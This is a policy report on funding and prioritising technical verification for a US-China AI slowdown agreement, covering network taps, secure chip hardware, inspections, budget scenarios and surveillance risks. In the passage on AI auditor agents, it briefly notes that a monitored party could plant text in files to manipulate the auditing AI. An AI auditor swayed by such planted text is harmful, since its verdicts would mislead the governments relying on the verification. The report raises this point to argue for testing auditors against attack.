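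The field relies heavily on Amodo. The firm was due to receive 30% of the 2024 round and hosted the chip for Kimpson's power measurements. It is building the recomputation pilot and helping to build ARIA's Arena. If Amodo ran out of money or moved to more profitable work, the first combined pilot could be delayed by a year or more while another team learned to do the job.

Amodo also says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. An engineer who spends a year building a tool that detects training may find that negotiators wanted to know which model a cluster was running.

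### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic made the most specific commitment, publicly promising a prototype that would "sign" a model's outputs so that anyone could trace them to a particular set of weights. FlashProve largely fulfills that promise, but it works only on whole-number versions of models, so it cannot yet sign Claude's ordinary answers to customers.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to continue this work. The AViD summary notes that proof of which model is running would help a developer detect insiders who tamper with its models. Companies have less reason to pay for equipment that shows a rival government what their clusters are doing.

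The July 2026 letter does not commit the companies that endorsed it to spend anything. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want neutral rules backed by government, because none of them can credibly slow down alone. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, asked companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. They could start cheaply by lending a few server racks to an outside team for a trial.

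### What governments have done

On 29 September, two months after the letter, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports the standards include independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

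This is the closest the US government has come to answering the letter, but it is a domestic arrangement. By early December, the US had no publicly known program to fund the international tools the employees had requested.

The independence of American oversight is also in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI center, which is supposed to be independent, have been reporting informally to a White House office. An agreement with China would need a body whose findings both governments could accept, and this arrangement would make it harder for the center to be that body.

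Chinese experts already have similar doubts about American safety testing. Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing cannot separate tests based on closed American models from the interests of the companies that make those models. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere to develop "verifiable safety" together, and says it is still at an early stage. The article is a sign of interest from a leading Chinese university, but it does not announce funding or a government policy.

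European governments have supported more practical work. Besides ARIA's program, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential computing for safety tests, and a government-funded European institute is hosting and attacking Lucid's testbed. These projects are small, but unlike the American pact, they have given engineers access to real machines.

### How small the field is

IFP's figure of barely 50 people working on technical verification is the best available starting point. The AViD workshop drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, but many of them probably do not work on AI agreements full time, since the program included general work on cryptography, secure hardware and software proofs. A reasonable estimate is 50 full-time researchers, with a range of 30 to 100.

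There are two rough ways to estimate spending. The first is to add up the grants:

| Source | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 flexHEG round and the Saturn Data grant | $4.6 million | Recommended or recorded grants |
| Longview's 2025 call | $2–10 million | Planned total |
| Relevant part of ARIA's program | $3–13 million | Assumes 5% to 20% of £50 million, at $1.30 to the pound |
| Total since 2024 | About $10–28 million | Some of it not yet spent |

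This leaves out the AViD grants, the incubator, private investment and whatever Anthropic, RAND and MIRI spend from their own budgets. The ARIA share is a guess, and a stricter definition of verification could reduce it to almost nothing.

The second way to estimate spending is to count people. Fifty researchers at $250,000 each, including equipment, would cost $12.5 million a year. If there are 30 to 100 people and each costs $150,000 to $300,000, the total is between $4.5 million and $30 million. The two methods give consistent estimates, but neither is precise enough to show whether spending rose in 2026.

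The chips alone in a data center with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each. The central estimate for a year of verification research is 0.4% of that, or the price of about 420 chips. Governments also spend far more on related technology. *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials* (Stan, 2026) describes a single Commerce Department award that would pay for verification research at this rate for 40 years.

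### What the money does not cover

The known grants are short. The flexHEG round called for prototypes in 12 months, and ARIA (2026) offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million for 3 to 18 months, with a possible renewal. A team that started the 30-month tap schedule on one of these grants would need to raise more money before finishing, possibly just as attackers were finding flaws that were expensive to fix.

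These rounds are too small to fund attack tests at the level of a state. At the same rate, a year's salaries for twenty specialists would cost about $5 million, which is more than the whole 2024 round and doesn't include laboratories or the racks destroyed in testing. Longview invited proposals for attack teams and competitions, but its budget also had to cover prototypes and enclosures.

Funders give even less attention to inspections and interviews, although these need the least new technology. The Survival and Flourishing Fund excluded projects unrelated to hardware, and Longview's call was also about hardware, so neither was meant for rehearsals with planted violations or better ways to protect whistleblowers. A three-month exercise with 20 people would cost about $1.25 million in salaries, which a single donor could afford.

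No funder has a plan to pay for installation either. Even within Cankaya's 10% cost limit, monitoring the data center with 100,000 H100s could cost up to $300 million, or 24 years of research spending at the central estimate. Companies or governments would have to pay, and neither has publicly committed to doing so.

Chinese engineers have had few ways to take part. In the 2024 round, companies and individuals could receive funding only if they were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. Charities elsewhere could apply, but might face stricter conditions. The AViD workshop's summary lists many American and European organizations but no Chinese ones.

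The joint paper by Shih and colleagues in November 2026 shows that Chinese researchers are willing to work on the subject with American and European ones. But it is a research agenda, and as far as is publicly known, Chinese and American engineers have not yet built a device together. The pilots at Amodo and Lucid use NVIDIA chips, so they will not show how often the same equipment would miss a violation or raise a false alarm in a cluster of Huawei chips.

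## Which approach to put first

A field of about 50 people cannot develop every verification method at full speed. Researchers largely agree on which methods deserve attention, but they disagree about which should come first and whether to drop any.

### The competing agendas

Cankaya argues that a field with a tight deadline has to bet on some approaches instead of keeping every option open. A shared goal would also make it easier to hire engineers and raise money. Cankaya would have engineers retrofit network taps now and examine samples of the records in secure evaluation environments, and would stop trying to build advanced chips that both rivals trust. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the secure environments if they became practical. Cankaya also lists work that could start immediately, such as better memory challenges, AI agents that inspect records, and a device that uses fixed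 circuits instead of software to strip hidden signals out of network traffic. Cankaya published the design in June 2026 to establish a consensus or bring disagreements into the open.

The flexHEG design would put a secure processor next to each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this processor to enforce rules as well as verify them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that a state could make verifiable claims about what its chips will do in the future. For example, it could show that they will stop a training run at an agreed limit. A tap would reveal that a run had exceeded the limit only after it happened.

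In *flexHEG*, a talk on the security requirements, Dalrymple (2025) emphasizes that the hardware must be able to adapt when policies change. This adaptability is a weaker reason to prefer flexHEG, because Cankaya's evaluation environment could also run new checks, even on old records.

Secure hardware also has commercial uses, which could attract money that work on treaties alone would not. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* says that data center companies could prove that nobody had altered their customers' workloads, and that exporters could set detailed limits on how buyers use AI chips. It recommends a publicly backed research program.

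Others would rely first on people. AI Frontiers proposes sending inspectors into the leading labs, and Scher and Thiergart would use physical access to make up for missing technology. Many people know something about a large AI project: Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably omit many data center and supplier staff. A secret project could involve far fewer people. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, says that states could set up people-based methods comparatively quickly, but that these methods are less suitable as an agreement's main support.

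Baker and colleagues want several layers of verification, each able in principle to verify compliance on its own. The layers would also protect each other. For example, a state would need engineers to sabotage a chip's design, and any of them could become a whistleblower. One person they interviewed, who had worked in chip manufacturing, said many people in the company would normally know about such a change.

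The value of extra layers depends on whether they can fail separately. If taps, power sensors and whistleblowers each have an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, at least one will expose it 88% of the time. But the same protected computers may analyze the data from both the taps and the power sensors. If the prover has secretly compromised those computers, only the whistleblowers can still expose the violation, and the chance falls to 50%.

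### What the priority lists have in common

Baker and colleagues and the Oxford report both published detailed lists of the research they consider most important:

| Area | Baker and colleagues | Oxford report |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Open designs for security circuits, and a way to check a scanned chip against its design | Whether confidential computing can withstand expert attackers, and whether rivals can check chips or make them together |
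| Devices outside the chips | Network taps, power sensors, and ways to analyze what they record | Devices that hash network traffic |
| A place to examine secrets | Small clusters that both sides can secure | A neutral data center that both sides have inspected |
| Physical protection | Tamper-proof enclosures for servers | Ways to inspect and monitor hardware, and movable data centers for militaries |
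| Checks on the records | Tests for data and code designed to fool a partial rerun | Tests of training data, code and users' exchanges with models |
| Finding flaws | Pilots, then attack tests by world-class teams | Repeated contests with rewards for finding flaws |

The third list is broader. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies. They name hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping commitments as one of five priorities that cut across all areas of AI safety. They think the remaining work is to make these tools efficient and build them into data centers. They do not choose between chips and taps, and acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research.

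All three lists therefore support hardware that can produce evidence without exposing secrets. The two detailed lists also both include devices that record traffic, a protected place to examine the records, physical security, and serious attempts to break the system. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both detailed lists and Casper and colleagues cite both.

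Neither detailed list includes research on whistleblower programs or interviews, but we can infer little about their value from this. Baker and colleagues filtered their list for difficult and neglected technical problems, and did not list challenges for these methods partly because their own research was unclassified. The Oxford report concentrates on hardware because hardware can examine computations in more detail and at larger scale. A funder who followed either list would still need a separate plan for inspections and interviews.

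The clearest disagreement is about chips. Baker and colleagues keep them on the list, as does the Oxford report, while Cankaya would largely drop them. The Oxford report suggests pairing new network devices with the confidential computing features already on sale, so that a flaw in one system would not necessarily affect the other. Cankaya doubts that commercial suppliers could resist foreign governments, or even their own.

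### The minimum design from Berkeley

The Future of Life Institute brought about 40 people together in Berkeley, California, for a workshop on what to build. They came from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits. Cankaya took part, as did James Petrie, one of flexHEG's designers, and Gabriel Kulp, an author of the RAND paper who attended in a personal capacity. Most participants agreed on a minimum design:

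1. The prover declares its workloads.
2. The verifier checks them with devices outside the AI chips, which engineers can retrofit to existing data centers.
3. A separate cluster examines confidential records and can send out only a very limited amount of information.

The design should work between great powers without either side having to trust the other's chips. It closely resembles Cankaya's plan. The participants' agreement carries some weight because they have different research agendas, but they agreed only on what to build first, and some had reservations.

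Participants left several engineering questions open. For a demonstration of a network tap, programmable network cards are easier to work with, but chips with configurable circuits offer better security. Strict security standards may require encryption that prevents a tap from reading the traffic, and participants discussed ways around this. Moving secrets safely into the verification cluster was another difficulty.

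They were also still discussing when and how to involve Chinese researchers and knew of almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. The November 2026 joint paper by Shih and colleagues suggests that this has begun to change. Chinese engineers should still have a chance to criticize the minimum design before anyone treats it as a standard.

### The questions behind the disagreement

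Much of the dispute comes from different expectations about the agreement itself:

| Question | One answer, and what it favors | Another answer, and what it favors |
|---|---|---|
| How soon might an agreement come? | Within a year: inspectors and traffic caps | In five years or more: taps, with secure hardware at the chip to follow |
| Can rivals trust any chip? | Yes, even advanced ones: security features inside AI chips | Only very simple ones: taps and computers supplied by each side, and later proofs |
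| How detailed will the rules be? | A shutdown or a ceiling on large training runs: counting chips and disconnecting racks | Rules on particular models and uses: taps with recomputation, or secure chips |
| How much access will states grant? | Entry to labs, with access to code and staff: inspectors | Entry to data centers only: taps. No regular entry: chips that report remotely, plus intelligence |

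**Timing.** IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, but nobody knows whether the talks will lead to an agreement. A short deadline does not rule out all technical methods. The Oxford report estimates that a crash program could provide workable verification for a few key data centers in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more computing power would take one to three years.

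**Trust in chips.** The record of nuclear arms control supports Cankaya's doubts about advanced chips, since specialists succeeded only with extremely simple ones. But the Oxford report points out that monitoring devices do not need the newest manufacturing technology, so rivals could make them together in an older factory. Baker and colleagues also classify flexHEG as a strong kind of network tap rather than a feature of the AI chip. Engineers could therefore take a middle position, starting with retrofitted taps and later moving some of the same checks into a processor beside the chip. The remaining question would be how complex that processor could become before one side stopped trusting it.

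Cankaya designs for the hardest case, in which the prover uses an approved model for a banned purpose. A system that could detect this could also detect unapproved models and secret training. But rerunning a request only confirms which model answered it, so a person or an automated system must then judge what the answer was for.

Cankaya suggests AI agents for this job and cites *Agentic Witnessing*, a design in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. A prover might plant text in the files to manipulate the auditor, so these agents also need to be tested against attacks.

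For rules that cover small uses of a powerful model, only chips and taps might be precise enough, according to Baker and colleagues. A small deployment involves too few people for whistleblowers to be reliable, and its power use could be smaller than the sensors' margin of error.

**Access.** States would also have to decide where to examine their secrets. The Oxford report's neutral data center would put the guards in one place, but the prover's secrets would have to leave its own buildings. Cankaya's default, an evaluation environment inside each monitored facility, would keep the secrets on site, but every additional environment would be another place where they could leak. Negotiators could settle this early, because engineers need the answer before they can design the security around the evaluation computers.

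### One design or many

Amodo takes the opposite view from Cankaya and wants many more teams to produce their own designs, each for verifying specific claims, a goal it calls "radical optionality". The field already works partly this way. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a program that covered confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, analog sensors and formal verification.

Amodo's approach makes sense if nobody knows which claims negotiators will want to check. Cankaya handles the same uncertainty by recording enough detail to check almost any rule, and wants to limit the number of hardware designs rather than the choice of rules. The two approaches are similar in practice, since Amodo's pilot combines network taps with recomputation, which are both central to Cankaya's design.

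The case for concentrating is strongest when a half-funded project is unlikely to produce anything useful. Suppose that one fully funded design has a 50% chance of working in time. If the same money supports two designs, each has a 35% chance, and if it supports three, each has a 20% chance. Assuming that they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

- 50% with one design;
- 58% with two;
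- 49% with three.

These chances are invented, but they show why a second design can be worth its cost while a third leaves too little money for each. The benefit disappears if both designs have the same weakness, such as dependence on a single engineering firm. Funders could reduce the waste by asking teams to publish shared components, such as a standard way to hash traffic, and letting them compete on the rest.

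On present evidence, the Berkeley design is the best focus for technical work. It uses equipment that could be installed in existing data centers, and it does not depend on establishing trust in advanced chips. Inspections deserve separate support because they could catch violations even if the taps failed.

### How a funder might divide $20 million

The following illustrative budget assumes that a researcher costs $250,000 a year, as in the earlier estimates, and that governments and companies would pay for installation.

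| Work | Agreement expected in one year | Agreement expected in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Trial inspections, interviews and whistleblower programs | $5 million | $2 million |
| Traffic caps and seals | $4 million | $1 million |
| Network taps, recomputation and evaluation environments | $5 million | $5 million |
| Independent attack tests | $4 million | $5 million |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | $0 | $2 million |
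| Secure hardware at the chip | $0 | $4 million |
| Reserve | $2 million | $1 million |
| **Total** | **$20 million** | **$20 million** |

With one year to prepare, $9 million goes to inspections and simple physical limits. Two three-month exercises with 20 people each would cost $2.5 million in salaries, which leaves $2.5 million for secure reporting channels and whistleblower support. Secure hardware gets nothing because no grant could put new chips into data centers in time. Taps still get $5 million because a few important sites might be ready within the year and the agreement would need better monitoring later.

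With five years, the share for inspections and simple limits falls to $3 million, and $6 million goes to proofs and secure hardware. The $4 million for hardware should go to one part, such as the guarantee processor, because the 2024 flexHEG round was about the same size and did not produce a complete system. A funder who thinks rivals will never trust a shared processor should move that $4 million to taps and proofs.

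Many funders will not know which deadline to expect. They would do better to start with the work that appears in both columns: $2 million for inspections and interviews, $1 million for caps and seals, $5 million for taps and $4 million for attack tests. That leaves $8 million of the $20 million, which they would have to allocate soon, because an agreement only a year away would need its trial inspections to start within months. Averaging the two columns would be worse because it would give secure hardware $2 million, which would come too late to help if the agreement were a year away and might be too little to finish a useful part if it were five years away.

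## Whether to build before there is an agreement

A funder could spend $20 million on verification and then find that no government wants to use the results. The case for spending it anyway rests on four premises:

1. Governments may suddenly want an agreement.
2. Most verification methods take longer to prepare than a crisis would allow.
3. Working methods give negotiators more kinds of agreement to choose from.
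4. Preparing the methods costs little compared with what is at stake.

"Building early" can mean anything from writing a paper to fitting devices to every AI chip in the world, and the objections to it depend on the stage.

| Stage | Rough cost | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $12.5 million a year at present | Nobody uses it |
| Published designs | Little beyond the research | Governments copy them for surveillance, or a first draft becomes the standard |
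| Pilots | Over $3 million for a rack; $37–50 million for a small secure data center | The host's secrets leak, or sponsors oversell a success |
| Installation across whole fleets | Up to about $60 billion worldwide | All of the above, on a far larger scale and harder to undo |

The pilot costs come from IFP, which took the second one from RAND. The last figure is Cankaya's limit, 10% of hardware cost, calculated for the world's 20.2 million chips at $30,000 each.

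### Testing the premises

Crises have pushed rivals into agreements before. Baker and colleagues point to the international responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could have a similar effect. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed less than ten months after the missile crisis, but it banned only tests that each side could already detect from outside the other's territory.

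In one of Scher and Thiergart's fictional scenarios, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless US development slows down. The two governments agree on monitoring, and most of it applies to the United States, which has about 80% of the chips. American negotiators who think of verification as a way to watch China should therefore also want good protection for the party under inspection.

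Political interest has grown, but there is still no agreement. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that by September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. A sudden demand for an agreement is plausible, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is.

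The premise about preparation time holds for most technical methods, but not for inspections or disconnecting racks. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation lasts 18.9 months. If engineers started work on network taps the day a pause began, the taps would be ready in 30 months, almost a year after cooperation had broken down. Both figures are illustrative, and a crisis would bring more money and staff.

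Better verification methods widen the choice of agreements. IFP warns that without tools for checking narrower limits, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. The cost of monitoring matters too. In Gan's model, halving it extends cooperation from 18.9 months to 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

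*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that a state may prefer an arms race to verification that reveals too much. Research on verification methods that protect confidential information is therefore more valuable than research that only makes inspection cheaper.

How much it costs to build early depends on the stage. A rough calculation supports paying for research and pilots. If AI chips last five years, the world's stock loses about $10 billion of its value each month. If governments agreed to a worldwide shutdown, and better tools let data centers reopen one month sooner, the tools would save about that much. Even a 1% chance of this would be worth $100 million, enough to fund eight years of research at the present rate. The calculation assumes that the tools would work and counts only the idle hardware. It does not justify spending $60 billion on installation before anyone has agreed on what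 to check.

### Surveillance and concentration of power

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. In Cankaya's design, for example, the prover keeps a record of its traffic, which in a data center that serves the public includes people's private conversations with chatbots. The records would stay in the prover's country, where the government could demand them and search them for its critics.

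Hiding the records from a foreign verifier with encryption would not necessarily prevent this. A computer that can check whether a model did forbidden research could also check whether a user asked about a banned political party. The prover's government might not need the verifier's help, since it could order the company to search its own copy of the records.

Baker and colleagues would monitor only large-scale computing, and suggest that a threshold as high as hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical. This would protect personal computers, universities and small companies. It would do little to protect people who use popular chatbots, because companies run those in the largest data centers. They would need legal limits on searching the records and on how long companies keep them.

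Leaving AI companies unmonitored could also concentrate power. IFP describes a company that automates its own research and keeps much stronger models for itself than it sells to the public. Monitoring could reveal this, but IFP also says governments should avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

Researchers have proposed four main safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Tests so far |
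|---|---|---|
| Monitor only large-scale computing | Intrusion on individuals and small organizations | None published |
| Require several parties to approve tests, rule changes and penalties | One government using the system for its own purposes | A demonstration with cooperative parties |
| Keep monitoring separate from the power to switch chips off | A verifier disabling a rival's data centers | None published |
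| Publish the designs | Hidden functions | Outsiders can inspect some software and circuits, but not yet a complete system |

The UK pilot of confidential computing demonstrated joint approval. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) reports that the pilot showed how several organizations could inspect the same code and then run it on each other's private data. The participants wanted it to succeed, so the pilot did not test what happens when one party tries to slip in a harmful program or refuses to approve a necessary one.

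The simplest way to separate monitoring from control is to use a tap that only copies traffic. Someone who misuses the tap may learn secrets but cannot stop the chips. FlexHEG can halt a training run, which removes this protection, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the devices could only monitor, states would have to respond to violations in other ways.

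Publishing designs lets critics look for hidden functions, although inspectors must still check that the factory followed them. Publication also helps governments that want surveillance equipment and have no interest in an agreement. That risk begins well before installation, and later safeguards cannot remove it. Publishing work on attacks, error rates or cryptographic proofs is less risky than publishing a complete system for recording and searching users' requests.

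### Could the equipment help thieves?

A monitoring device gives attackers another way into a data center. Research teams can largely avoid this risk by using public models, and pilot projects can use dummy models with invented secrets. The risk is harder to avoid once devices are installed, because they would sit next to models worth billions of dollars.

Proposals therefore restrict what the equipment can send out. Suppose an evaluation environment gives 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts a day. An attacker who controlled every verdict could send out only 10,000 bits a day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about two million years. But stealing a one-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than a day, so a limit that protects a model's weights may not protect the ideas behind it. The parties would also need to limit the number of checks and investigate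 unusual patterns of failure.

These limits work only if the device has no hidden way to send data. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access may need less than $1,000 of equipment to break it.

According to IFP, well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal model weights, but a flawed device could undo companies' efforts to stop them. The best response is to keep new devices away from valuable models until independent attackers have tested them.

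### False confidence

A state that trusts weak verification may restrain itself while its rival cheats. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other side is cheating. If the checks catch cheating half the time and never raise false alarms, a clean result should lower that estimate to 11%. But if the government wrongly believes they catch 95% of cheating, it will lower the estimate to about 1%.

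Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and the consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice. Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that combats money laundering. The argument is sound, but a government cannot tell whether detection is good enough unless it knows roughly how often the checks fail.

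More research therefore tends to reduce false confidence, as long as it includes attack tests and researchers publish the failures. False confidence is more likely when a sponsor presents a pilot as proof that an agreement would be safe, or when officials treat every result as a pass or fail. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for an explanation and moving to closer inspection, a temporary halt at one cluster and partial penalties. Negotiators could agree on these steps before the first suspicious result.

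### Building for the wrong rules

Nobody knows which rules a future agreement would contain. MIRI's November 2025 draft limits the number of operations in a training run. In September 2026, Wagman proposed that countries agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does itself, and slow specified work when those signs appear. Two months later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable. A device that only counts operations could not check compliance with either of the later proposals.

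Baker and colleagues note that a rule engineers can check, such as a limit on operations or a test score, may fail to capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. They also point out that checking very different rules involves much of the same work, namely establishing which models, data and code the prover used. Engineers can do this work before diplomats settle the rules.

However, flexible equipment makes surveillance easier, because a device that accepts any test could serve any government's purposes. A device with one fixed test is hard to misuse but may soon be obsolete. A reasonable compromise is to make the equipment flexible but require both sides to approve each new test. Until an agreement exists, engineers can keep their options open by running pilots on a few racks and avoiding permanent changes to chips.

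### If governments do not want an agreement

Participants in the Berkeley workshop disagreed about whether proven verification tools would change leaders' decisions. Some thought the tools would, because fear of a rival's secret progress is the most common argument for racing. Others thought that governments currently see more to gain than to lose from faster AI, and that being able to verify an agreement would not change this.

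Evidence for the more pessimistic view comes from both countries. In September 2026 US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese experts told the newspaper that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but is largely unwilling to make and keep robust commitments. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replying that it "did not end well for the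 Soviet Union."

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Gan's model only partly supports this. In the model, both countries can gain from a pause, but a race is also stable because neither gains by stopping alone. Verification could make a pause possible, but governments might still not choose it. For example, they delayed a full nuclear test ban long after monitoring had become good enough.

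Bargaining power may matter more than verification in getting China to sign an agreement. Goldstein and Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational American response to China's progress was to collaborate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), they add that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

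Chips are an obvious source of such pressure. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and to sell large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China condemned the rules. But it extended its pause on export curbs for three critical minerals while it waited to see how strictly Washington would enforce its new rules, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The extension shows that Beijing wants to keep the trade truce, but not that it would accept limits on AI to do so. Rhodium Group says in *Recursive Self-Denial* that Washington could either bargain with its technology controls or enforce them strictly, but thinks a middle path is more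 likely.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest. The column cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television that such talks could become another attempt to contain China. Linking the talks to the economic contest could confirm that suspicion.

Even if Goldstein and Salib are right, an agreement reached under pressure would still need verification, because a state that signs reluctantly has more reason to cheat. But pressure could make weaker verification sufficient. If the threat of new chip controls doubled what a state would lose from being caught cheating, the chance of detection needed to deter it would halve, from one in three to one in six in the earlier example. The threat works only if the United States has relaxed its controls or has stronger ones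 in reserve, because China cannot lose access to chips it already cannot buy.

If no agreement is reached, most of the money spent on treaty-specific research will be wasted. That risk is tolerable for research and pilots, but it is a good reason not to install equipment everywhere before there is an agreement.

### Critics who reject a slowdown

Johnson objects that the United States would fall behind. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country can slow down without falling behind because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Lifland and colleagues add that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies learn from or steal would be less capable. These arguments depend, respectively, on China remaining behind in computing power and continuing to rely on American work. Verification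 answers the objection more directly, since it would let the United States make its own restraint conditional on China's.

Other critics oppose even a mutual slowdown because it could delay medical cures and economic growth. For them, better verification has a drawback because it makes a slowdown easier to agree on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the concern that American commitments about the use of powerful AI might help adversaries coerce the United States. It adds that similar commitments by other countries could be valuable.

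IFP replies that the alternative may be a cruder policy, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centers. More precise tools could let governments restrict the most dangerous research while medical and commercial work continued. This argument should persuade critics who expect the public to demand some kind of limit, but it will not persuade those who think the risks are small and governments would use any tool they had. Research on verification cannot settle how dangerous AI is.

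### Uses that need no treaty

Some of this work could pay for itself. Harack lists several possible customers:

- Users could confirm which model was answering them and gain confidence that nobody was copying their data.
- Outside auditors could examine training data and model weights without taking them away. Today most can only ask a model questions.
- Companies could use one system to show that they comply with their own standards, national law and international rules, instead of preparing separate evidence for each.
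- Countries that buy AI services from abroad could require proof that the provider cannot keep their data.

Chip exporters could also gain customers if governments replaced some bans on whole countries with limits on particular uses, as Baker and colleagues suggest they might.

IFP is less optimistic about private funding because it says most promising verification technologies are still too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone, and much of the work has no clear commercial potential. The two views are compatible because they mostly concern different products. Businesses will pay for confidential computing and faster proofs, which protect customers from a careless or dishonest supplier. They have little reason to pay for a network tap that a hostile government can trust, or to test an enclosure against an attacker with a state's resources. Donors and governments would get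 more for their money by funding that work.

Domestic regulation could fill some of the gap. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. They estimate that limiting research on stronger models to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. The audits would also give inspectors practice at working out what a company's chips were doing and why, which many international agreements would require.
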